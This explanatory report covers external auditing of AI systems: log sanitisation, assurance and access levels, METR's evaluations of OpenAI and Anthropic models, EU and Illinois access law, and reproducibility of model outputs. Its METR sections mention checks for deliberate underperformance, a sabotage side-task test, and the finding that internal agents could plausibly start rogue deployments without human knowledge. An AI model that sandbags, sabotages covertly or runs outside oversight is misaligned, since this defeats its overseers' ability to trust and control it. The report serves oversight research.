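OpenAI rejects the accusations and says it was protecting its users, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the July motion. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that at the start of November the parties were also waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could decide central questions without a trial.

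### What a sanitising record should state

Disputes about redaction are hard to settle if only one side has seen the original. A sanitising record is a short document that accompanies a sanitised log and explains what changed. For the shop's log, it might read as follows:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Method | Pattern matching for keys and account numbers; a language model for names, employers and illnesses |
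| Version | Release 3.2 of the software, with the exact model and instructions; run on 2 April |
| Fields changed | Names and employers replaced with codes; illnesses generalised; keys removed; times and tool results untouched |
| Measured miss rate | 6 of 200 identifiers missed in 1,000 randomly chosen entries; 11 harmless passages wrongly removed |
| Links preserved | Same code for the same customer throughout; codes for employers change every month |
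| Holder of the original | The shop's data-protection officer, until 31 December; the shop also holds the matching table |

Companies are most likely to leave out the miss rate. Oin checked all 35 software logs for web addresses, keys and similar secrets before publishing them, and saved a privacy-audit file with each. The check found nothing to redact, but it could find only what its patterns covered. To measure what it missed, someone has to read a random sample, or plant artificial identifiers in a copy of the log and count how many the check misses.

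In the example, the software missed six of 200 identifiers, a rate of 3% with a 95% interval of roughly 1.4% to 6.4%. If the sample is typical of the shop's 10 million sessions, they contain about 2 million identifiers, and about 60,000 would remain after sanitising. The record should also give the miss rate for each type of identifier. If all six misses were usernames in file paths, and the sample contained only ten such usernames, the software missed 60% of them and none of the other 190 identifiers. The shop could then fix the problem with one more pattern. Even a thorough check measures only the identifiers that reviewers recognise, so it can't rule out the combinations of ordinary details that exposed people in the experiments of Xin and colleagues.

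Auditors can use the number of wrongly removed passages to judge how suspicious a gap in the logs is. If the software often deletes harmless text, a missing line is weak evidence that the company was hiding something, but auditors have more reason to ask for the original when such errors are rare.

Sanitising logs removes protection against tampering, but the company can restore some of it. Before changing anything, the company can hash each original entry together with a long random value and deposit the hashes with an outside party. The random value stops anyone from using the hash to work out the entry's contents by guessing. An auditor who later views the originals in a secure setting can use the random values to confirm that they match the deposited hashes, then compare them with the sanitised version line by line.

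## Access, and the terms on which evaluators are shown material

The access level is how much of a system and its documents an evaluator may see or use. The assurance level is how much confidence an audit is designed to give, and what the auditor accepts without checking. An auditor who reads original logs in a secure setting sees more than an auditor who receives a sanitised copy, but will not necessarily reach a more reliable conclusion.

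Suppose the electronics shop opens its prompts, refund logs and incident records to two auditors. One reviews entries the manager picked and accepts a written statement that they are typical. The other draws a random sample and compares it with the payment company's records. Both have the same access, but only the second auditor could catch a manager hiding the worst cases. Access still limits the assurance an audit can give, because without the refund logs even a careful auditor could not work out how often the assistant pays out wrongly.

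### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models.

| Level | Length | Main evidence | What auditors take on trust | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with its reasoning and token scores; filters switched on and off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
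| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals; safety documents; past incidents; samples of training and testing logs; staff interviews | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving them | Problems in systems they did not sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
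| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout the infrastructure; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Well-studied cryptography is sound | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

For a deployed system, the biggest difference is between AAL-1 and AAL-2. At AAL-1, auditors can switch filters off to see whether a refusal came from the model or a filter, but they might be testing a configuration that no customer uses. At AAL-2, they confirm that the model and system they examine are the ones the company has deployed, for example by comparing statistical signatures of the outputs, much as Gao, Liang and Guestrin did for hosts of Llama models. They also rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations, which should reveal whether it reported only the favourable ones.

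Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for leading companies. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-year, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if companies and funders invested soon. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, and so have an interest in the growth of auditing.

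Each level combines access, time, methods and rules on the auditor's independence, but in practice an audit can match a level on some of these and not others. METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents, for example, drew on evidence detailed by the standards of AAL-2 but involved only six days at the company. Readers would learn less from a label of AAL-1 or AAL-2 than from separate descriptions of the access, the time and the untested assumptions.

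### Access levels, false negatives and false positives

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe access alone. They separate access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed, and from these they build three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
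|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

The AL numbers do not correspond to the assurance level (AAL) numbers. For example, AAL-1 includes token scores, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box access, so even an audit with limited assurance may need access close to AL2.

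Deeper access makes an evaluator less likely to report a false negative, which here means missing a dangerous capability that the model has. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of beginning its reply to a dangerous request with the word "Certainly", and always complies once it has done so. An evaluator who sees only replies would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. One who sees token probabilities could read that probability from a single request. Access to the model's reasoning helps the evaluator distinguish a refusal from a lack of ability, and the evaluator can use a list of the company's safeguards to choose which ones to attack.

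A false positive is an overestimate of a dangerous capability. For example, an agent might pass a hacking test because someone left the solution in its sandbox. An evaluator with enough time could read the records of the run, fix the sandbox and repeat the test, but one with a deadline the next morning might report the pass. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. They say the longest evaluation periods exceed 20 business days.

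More access does not automatically reduce both errors. An evaluator who tries more attacks will find more real weaknesses but also more attacks that succeed by chance, and has to repeat the promising attacks to tell the two apart. The argument for more time is therefore strongest when the evaluator also has the run records and harness documentation.

### Three arrangements between METR and AI companies

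METR has published unusually detailed accounts of the terms on which companies showed it material. According to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access and free use of their models.

| | GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Claude Opus 4.6 risk report | Frontier Risk Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | August and November 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
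| Companies | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI |
| Material shown | The models, their reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a list of questions | The unredacted report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | Each company's most capable internal models, with raw reasoning, and non-public information about their use |
| Control of publication | OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's text | Anthropic could redact or veto METR's review | Each company controlled its own non-public information but had no right to approve the report |
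| Withdrawal | OpenAI could withhold its approval | Anthropic could use its veto, though METR was free to say that a review was under way | A company could leave without any public notice until it had approved information for release |

#### OpenAI's assertions about its models

METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (METR, 2025) states that the answers increased METR's confidence that the test results were not misleading. Readers could not judge the answers because the published evaluation omitted the checklist's specific language. It also omitted some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Lucas Sato of METR listed these omissions in an online comment and said that none of them affected the conclusions or tone.

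METR was more open about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and published a summary of the assurances it had accepted without verifying them. Most of them concern facts that OpenAI's own records could confirm or refute:

| OpenAI's assertion | Records that could test it |
|---|---|
| It had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Training code and the rules for rewarding the model |
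| The capabilities METR measured fitted the trend in effective training compute | Records of computing use |
| It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results | Internal evaluation results, item by item |
| It had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically | Documentation of its internal harnesses |
| It did not rely on the model for critical safety work, or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight | Permissions and operational logs for internal use |

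METR looked for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming and found none in the model's reasoning, but described its evidence as weak. A false assertion about training or missing tools would have made a false negative more likely, because METR's tests would have understated what the model could do. The assertions still had some value, because a company that makes a specific claim in writing risks having a later incident or a former employee show that it was false. An auditor aiming for AAL-2 would need to see at least some of the records in the right-hand column.

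When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI also supplied a setup guide for its Codex harness and a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one with fewer safeguards. OpenAI still had the right to review and approve the text, but METR had an informal understanding that it would check only for confidential material. METR was also free to publish anything that depended only on public information. Even so, it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

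#### Anthropic's unredacted risk report

In February 2026 Anthropic asked METR to review its argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought publishing them would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm to itself. METR reported that the redacted material had little influence on its conclusions.

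Anthropic's answers to METR's questions mattered more, and they did not all favour the company. One test measured how well the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model's true score was probably lower than the published one. Someone who read only the risk report would not have learned this. The disclosure made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

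Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft review. In its review of the new version, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. It published both reviews and advises readers to start with the one that covers the original report (METR, 2026). This is a good safeguard, because otherwise a company that fixes its report before publication may appear to have needed no correction.

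Before publication, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's. Anthropic did not use its veto. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was more confident in that judgment partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which METR could have known without private access.

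METR has also published unwelcome conclusions after seeing a company's private material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers a different Anthropic report from the same month, found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. However, rights to approve or veto a review can do harm even when unused, if evaluators soften their wording in advance.

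#### Four companies and a silent exit

For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. As a courtesy, METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication, and it made minor edits in response. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. The companies had no veto over this conclusion, which they might otherwise have been tempted to block.

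Companies that can leave silently can also keep serious problems out of the published report. Suppose five companies join such a project, each has an independent 20% chance that the evaluation finds a serious problem, and any company with such a finding leaves. The chance that at least one leaves is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, yet the report never contains a serious problem. METR's readers cannot tell whether anyone left. An evaluator could reveal departures by naming the participants at the start, or by publishing how many joined and how many finished, though fewer companies might then agree to take part.

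METR says it mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It attributes some of these choices to its need for good working relationships with the companies it assesses.

### When most of the evidence stays private

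Under more recent terms, evaluators can tell readers when evidence is missing, but readers still do not see that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

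*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close that estimate was to the threshold.

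METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. With the Opus 4.6 report, METR could say that redactions had hardly affected the conclusions. Readers of this review have to trust METR's judgement of evidence that other evaluators cannot examine.

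### What European law lets the Commission see

Voluntary arrangements last only as long as companies agree to them. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models (models that can do a wide range of tasks) and to appoint independent experts to do this work. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, sets out the details.

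Under Article 2, access must suit the aims of the evaluation. It may include source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while someone is using it. It may extend to every level of access the provider's employees have. The provider must avoid technical or other constraints that would materially impede the evaluation.

Article 91 of the AI Act adds a power to request documents. The Commission can ask for the technical documentation that the Act requires, which for the most capable models includes evaluation strategies and results, and for any additional information it needs to assess compliance. Neither article refers specifically to evaluation suites, harness documents or usage logs. On a plain reading, which is not settled law, the two powers reach the following:

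| Material | Access under Article 2 | Request under Article 91 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, hosting infrastructure, system state | Named | Seldom needed |
| Deployment configuration | Likely, if it is on the hosting infrastructure | Likely |
| Evaluation suites | Arguable, through employee-level access | Strategies and results are covered; test items only if needed to assess compliance |
| Harness documents | Source code is named, but manuals and settings are not | If needed to assess compliance |
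| Usage logs | Arguable, if they are on the hosting infrastructure | If needed to assess compliance, subject to data-protection law |

The Commission could make a good case for seeing logs to check whether a provider had reported a serious incident, but a weaker one for seeing them to find out how often users come to harm. Article 2 also ties access to the elements of "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and a provider could argue that a customer's conversations are not an element of a model.

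Both powers apply to whoever provides the model. The shop in our example rents its model, so the Commission could use them to examine the model without seeing the shop's instruction about refunds or its order lookup. Only the Commission and the experts it appoints hold these powers, so they give a university researcher or consumer group no right of access. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice commit to giving outside evaluators adequate access, information and time, but the code does not define these in practical terms.

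The regulation also lets the Commission require a provider to disable logging that could record the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. This keeps the test questions out of the provider's logs. But nobody could later use those logs to establish what the evaluators did, so the Commission would have to keep a reliable record of its own.

Experts must keep what they see confidential and have suitable security. When judging their independence, the Commission must consider any contracts they had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts could count against evaluators such as METR, whose experience comes from agreements with the companies, though they do not automatically disqualify an expert.

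### What an Illinois audit could test

From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 gives auditors of large frontier developers a right to all material reasonably necessary for the audit. This is broader than a right to inspect a model, because it could include release decisions, test records, harness documents and logs, depending on the audit.

A right to the material an audit requires does not guarantee that anyone will measure how often the deployed system does harm. Suppose an auditor has to decide whether a developer followed its own safety framework, which requires a certain test before each release. The auditor would need the framework, the test results, and evidence that the developer tested the version it released. A developer with a weak framework could pass this audit by following it. The auditor would also have no obvious reason to request a random sample of users' conversations, unless the framework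 promised to monitor them.

### Security and trade-secret objections

Companies object that outside access could expose their most valuable assets. An evaluator could copy weights, learn how to defeat a filter, or unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues add that supervising evaluators takes time from staff a company may need elsewhere.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rate these risks for each kind of access. Their paper comes from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, and draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from AI companies. Google supported the project, which gives one of the companies that would have to grant access a link to the findings. The paper argues for safer access rather than less of it. These are the risks it rates as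 high:

| What the evaluator can reach | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| Changing the model's internals | Manipulation of the model; bypassing safeguards; use for real-world harm; access that outlasts permission |
| Reading the model's internals | Model theft; accidental exposure |
| Training data | Rebuilding the model's capabilities; accidental exposure |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials; access that outlasts permission |
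| Ordinary queries | Bypassing safeguards |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Tools and other software around the model | Access that outlasts permission |
| Configuration, including system prompts | None |

A rating of high means that the access is a primary route to the harm, not that the harm is likely. Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical. Even so, by these ratings, a company that already lets an evaluator query its model takes on little extra risk by also showing the system prompt, which weakens a common objection to sharing it. The case for secrecy is much stronger for weights than for most other material an evaluator needs. The table has no row for operational logs or incident records, where the main danger is to users' privacy and sanitised copies can reduce it.

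Most of the paper's examples are not leaks by evaluators. The closest case is Meta's release of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, after which the full model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. That leak is a good reason not to hand out copies of weights, but it has little bearing on whether an auditor should be allowed to read a harness manual in a company's office.

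The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, accepts a role for outsiders. As Hurel and colleagues summarise its position, third parties can complement internal testing by confirming that a developer's evaluations are sound, testing its claims with independent methods, and adding to its capacity. The access they need depends on the role. Someone confirming a developer's evaluation needs its suite and harness, while someone using independent methods may need to change the model or its filters.

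### Ways to show material securely

On-site review is the simplest option for documents and logs. Evaluators read the material at the company's premises or on a monitored device it supplies, and take away only agreed notes. This prevents most copying but limits the time and software available for analysis. It would work better for the shop's prompts and filter rules than for 10 million conversations.

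A clean room is an isolated physical or digital space for examining sensitive material. Companies planning a merger use clean rooms together with "clean teams", whose members may see confidential information but have no part in the business decisions it could influence. The Commission's regulation has a similar arrangement for companies that may be fined. Named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the Commission's documents unredacted, but cannot show them to the company they represent. If they take a job with that company or a competitor during the investigation or within three years of its end, they must tell the Commission.

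These methods cannot make evaluators forget what they have seen, and METR has seen confidential material from at least four competing developers. A company can divide the most sensitive material between several evaluators, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, but then no single person might see how the parts fit together. Confidentiality agreements can impose penalties for leaks, but if they also give the company power over the evaluator's conclusions, it can use them to suppress unfavorable findings.

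Security monitoring can conflict with the independence of a test. Hurel and colleagues recommend that companies log and review evaluators' sessions, which would help the companies notice someone extracting a model through repeated queries. Brundage and colleagues want evaluation environments in which the company cannot observe the tests. A compromise would be to let the company record who connected and how much data left the system, while someone else keeps the record of the evaluators' questions.

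Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor, could let an evaluator run tests on a developer's model without either side seeing the other's material. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in production.

With staged access, an evaluator begins with the least sensitive material and asks for more as questions arise. This keeps disclosure proportionate to the evaluator's questions, but the evaluator has to notice what is missing, as METR did with OpenAI's first transcripts. A company could make this easier by first providing a full inventory of its records, with dates and quantities, and letting the evaluator choose a sample. The shop could list all sessions that used the refund tool without revealing the text of any conversation.

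If a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, that is, to count the refusal against the company. Under the milder financial auditing standards they cite, accountants who cannot obtain enough evidence qualify their opinion or decline to give one. They give an adverse opinion only when the evidence shows that the accounts are wrong. The milder rule suits cases where a company has a plausible security reason for refusing. If the shop withheld its refund logs, an auditor could still report how the assistant behaved in tests, but should decline to say how often it had mistakenly refunded real customers.

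## Recording how far an audit's results can be reproduced

If an auditor reads the shop's refund logs in a secure room, readers of the audit cannot repeat the work. The auditor can still report each result's reproducibility level, meaning whether another party could obtain the result again, what materials they would need, and how closely their result would match.

An audit report needs to say more than that its results are "reproducible", because people use the word for very different checks. *Overcoming Barriers to Computational Reproducibility* (Hornung, Németh et al., 2026) compared the policies of nine scientific journals. The Journal of Statistical Software requires every table, figure and other output in a paper to be reproducible, whereas Technometrics requires this of only one table or figure.

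### Repeatability, reproducibility and replicability

The most widely used definitions in computing come from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results others have checked. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* uses "artifact" for any digital object that researchers create for a study or that the study produces, such as code, data or logs.

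| Term | Meaning in ACM's current definitions |
|---|---|
| Repeatability | Researchers can get their own result again |
| Reproducibility | A separate team gets the same result with "the author's own artifacts" |
| Replicability | A separate team gets the same result with artifacts that it has built entirely by itself |

Until 2020, ACM used the last two terms the other way round. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that ACM swapped them on the advice of a standards body, to match other sciences. ACM left the original documents unchanged, so a "Results Replicated" badge on a 2019 paper means that its results were reproduced in ACM's current sense.

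Under ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), a second result should agree with the first within a tolerance acceptable for that type of experiment, and any difference should leave the paper's main claims intact. Hornung and colleagues define computational reproducibility more strictly, as obtaining exactly the same final results without the authors' help. An auditor who writes "reproduced" therefore has to state the tolerance as well.

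*The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) distinguishes three degrees of reproducibility by what stays the same when an experiment is repeated. Suppose a shop claims that a new version of its assistant gives better advice on returns than the old one. If a second tester gets the same replies from both versions, the experiment is outcome reproducible. If the replies differ but the same analysis still favours the new version, it is analysis reproducible. If the tester uses a different analysis, such as customer ratings, and still concludes that the new version is better, it is interpretation reproducible.

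Gundersen adds a code for what the second team received: R1 for a written description only, R2 for a description and code, R3 for a description and data, and R4 for all three. OR4 therefore means that the second team got the same outcome using all three, and IR1 means that it reached the same interpretation using only the description. *PRIMAD-LID* (2026), a framework for computational reproducibility, still builds on the three degrees.

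Gundersen sees little value in rerunning the same program on the same hardware, because only the person running it changes. That is reasonable in science, where the aim is to learn whether a finding holds more generally. In an audit, an exact rerun also checks whether the company reported its result honestly. But the rerun repeats any mistake in the test itself, such as a wrong answer key, so an audit may also need an independently built test.

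### Five results an audit can report

Many audits cannot rerun the system at all, and the existing terms do not cover those cases well. An auditor could use five categories:

| Result | What the second party does | What it needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical output | Runs the system again and gets the same text | The system, exact inputs and settings, matching hardware and software | The test may measure the wrong thing |
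| Equivalent scores | Runs the test again and gets a score within a stated margin | Access to the system, the evaluation suite, the harness settings | The same flaws in the suite affect both scores |
| Same conclusion from a new setup | Builds its own test and reaches the same conclusion | Access to the system and a precise statement of the claim | The original figure may still be inaccurate |
| Recomputation from saved outputs | Recalculates the scores from stored replies | The replies, the grader and the scoring rules | The replies may not have come from the system named |
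| Inspection only | Reads the records and checks that they are complete and consistent | Documents and logs | Nobody has obtained the result a second time |

These categories do not form a simple ranking. Recomputing a score can reproduce it exactly without anyone using the system, but a new test may support the conclusion more strongly even if its score differs. Claims within one audit can also fall into different categories. For example, the shop's auditor might rerun the test on returns but only inspect the record of the $180 refund.

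*SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) shows how much others can recompute when the original data must stay private. The researchers tested two companies' language models on 200 real security incidents from one organisation in the financial sector. The models drafted response plans, and a program checked the plans against rules, such as one requiring approval before staff restore a computer. Because the raw incident files could not leave the organisation, the researchers released anonymised versions, along with the list of possible actions, the rules and the checking program. Others can use these to derive the published results again, but they still have to trust the step from the raw files to the anonymised ones. When the researchers repeated the experiment three times, the rate of rule violations stayed between 87.0% and 87.5%.

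Where even anonymised data are too sensitive to publish, Hornung and colleagues suggest publishing artificial data, along with the results of running the same script on both the artificial and the real data. If a second party can reproduce the artificial results, the real ones are probably reproducible too. Reproducing the artificial results is weaker evidence in an audit, because it shows that the script works but not that the company ran it on an accurate copy of the real log.

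### Rerunning a system and replaying a decision

Rerunning a system shows what it does now, whereas replaying a past decision means feeding the original inputs through the settings in force at the time. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) builds this distinction into a program that sits between an AI agent and its tools. The program allows each proposed action, refuses it or sends it to a person, and records a hash of the rules it applied.

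Suppose the shop's rules allowed refunds of up to $200 without approval in March, and the shop lowered the limit to $100 in May. If an auditor replays the $180 refund under the March rules, the program allows it. If the auditor submits the same request as a new one in May, the program sends it to a manager. The auditor can use the replay to check whether the assistant followed the rules in force at the time, and the new request to check whether the same refund could go through now. An auditor who confused the two might conclude that the shop broke the $100 limit in March, before it took effect.

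The replay is exact because fixed rules, not a language model, make the decision. It takes the proposed refund as given, so it doesn't test whether the model would propose it again. Replaying the proposal would require a model that always gives the same output for the same input, and most deployed systems don't do this.

### Why identical prompts get different answers

The most obvious reason outputs differ between runs is sampling. At any temperature above zero, the serving software picks each token partly at random. A tester can set the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the top-scoring token, or fix the seed, the number used to generate the random choices, so that those choices repeat. But outputs often differ even then, because the tokens' scores change slightly from run to run.

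They change because computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer kept only three digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 again changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240.

The same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical results every time, and so does a language model if the server receives exactly the same set of requests. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) therefore rejects the common assumption that the order varies because a graphics processor (GPU) does thousands of calculations at once and they finish unpredictably.

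The set of requests varies. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic) split up long sums differently depending on the batch size, which depends on how busy the service is. A customer's question to the shop's assistant can therefore get a different answer when more people are using the same server, even though their text isn't part of the customer's conversation.

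Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". A tiny rounding difference can change one token, and because the model then continues from different text, the rest of the reply can change too.

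The lab then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical. The test covered only one prompt and one model, but identical answers are what we would expect mathematically when the order of addition is fixed. They are guaranteed only on the same hardware with the same software versions.

### The cost of identical output

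Fixing the order of the arithmetic slows the server down, because the fastest way to divide the work depends on the batch. In a separate test with the smaller model Qwen3-8B, Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short replies on one GPU. The standard software took 26 seconds and the first batch-invariant version took 55. A version with one improved kernel took 42 seconds, 62% longer than the standard software.

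Others have since reduced this overhead. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of the serving software SGLang built on these kernels, and Hatta gives the remaining overhead as about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) addresses servers where only some requests need repeatable output. In its test, one such request shared a server with ten others, and the batch-invariant kernels cut the total speed by 56% because all eleven had to use them. The paper proposes generating text with the fast kernels, checking the tokens that need to be repeatable, and going back to redo any that fail. The overhead is then roughly proportional to the share of requests that need repeatable output.

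*CoRun* (2026) keeps the standard kernels and instead holds the batch shape constant by padding it with filler. This works because most kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. The system's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of batch-invariant methods. Those methods can cut throughput by up to 74%, so repeatable output may still reduce throughput even with these gains.

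Repeatable output is useful to auditors mainly because any difference in it shows that something in the system has changed. If the shop's host offered it, an auditor could send the same 20 prompts each week and detect a change from a single different word. With ordinary serving, the auditor would need a statistical test to distinguish a system change from the effects of rounding. But if the host used special kernels only for auditors, they would be testing a slightly different configuration from the one that serves customers.

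### Checking single training steps in Open-1B

A system that repeats its output on one machine may still produce different output on another. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Open-1B*, call repeatability on one machine "determinism" and reserve "reproducibility" for bit-for-bit identical results on different kinds of hardware. Processors can differ in the order in which they add numbers, whether they round once or twice when they multiply and add, how they treat numbers very close to zero, and which random numbers they produce from a given seed. Donaghy and colleagues, who work at the company Gensyn, wrote a software library that imposes one convention for each of these.

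They used it to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 48 GPUs over 29.5 days. They released all the pretraining data, the code, a copy of the weights from every 100th step, and a hash of the state after each step. An auditor with an ordinary computer can check a step as follows:

1. The auditor restores the state of the model before the step.
2. The computer works through each GPU's share of the training data in turn.
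3. It combines the results in the same order as the original cluster and updates the weights.
4. The auditor compares the hash of the new state with the published one.

Xia and colleagues' audit of outsourced fine-tuning also replayed training steps, but the auditor's hardware had to match the provider's. Open-1B removes that condition, so many more people could take part. Many would be needed, because nobody can replay the whole run on one machine. At the batch size used for most of the training, 400 billion tokens come to about 85,000 steps. Checking later steps would not reveal a single altered step, because they build on the state it left behind. If volunteers checked a random 1% of steps, they would have a 1% chance of finding it.

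Donaghy and colleagues say that this design "definitively proves" how the model was trained, but that is true only once auditors have checked every step. They also describe the arithmetic library as proprietary, so auditors depend on Gensyn's software unless someone writes an independent version.

The paper reports that training this way takes about five times as long as well-optimised ordinary training, not counting the hashing. With a hash at every step, as in the released run, the cluster processed 169,000 tokens per second, compared with 1,136,000 for the ordinary software, which is nearly seven times as fast. Partly because of this slowdown, Open-1B saw a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, OLMo 2 1B, and scored lower on benchmarks. An auditor who suspects a hidden backdoor can use the method to establish which data and procedure produced a set of weights, but not what a product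 built on those weights does for its users.

### Testing whether a rerun is close enough

Most auditors of deployed systems will have to settle for equivalent scores. Suppose the shop and an auditor agree, before the auditor reruns a test, to treat any true difference of less than 3 percentage points as unimportant. The shop reports that its assistant answered 83% of test messages correctly, and the auditor's rerun gets 81.4%.

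The observed difference of 1.6 points is inside that margin, but part of it could be chance. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, with scores p₁ and p₂ and n items each, the difference has a standard error of

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

and the 90% confidence interval is

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.645 · SE

The auditor can call the scores equivalent if the whole interval lies between −3 and +3. The interval is 90% rather than the more usual 95% because the auditor tests each end of the margin separately, each time with a 5% error rate.

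| Items per run | Difference | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −1.6 points | −5.6 to +2.4 | Equivalence not shown |
| 5,000 | −1.6 points | −2.9 to −0.3 | Reproduced within the margin, though slightly lower |

With 500 items, the true score could have fallen by more than 5 points or risen by 2, so the auditor has shown neither that the scores differ nor that they match. With 5,000 items, the interval excludes zero, so the second score is probably lower, but the drop is too small to matter by the standard agreed in advance. With these same two scores, the auditor would need about 4,040 items per run to reach this conclusion.

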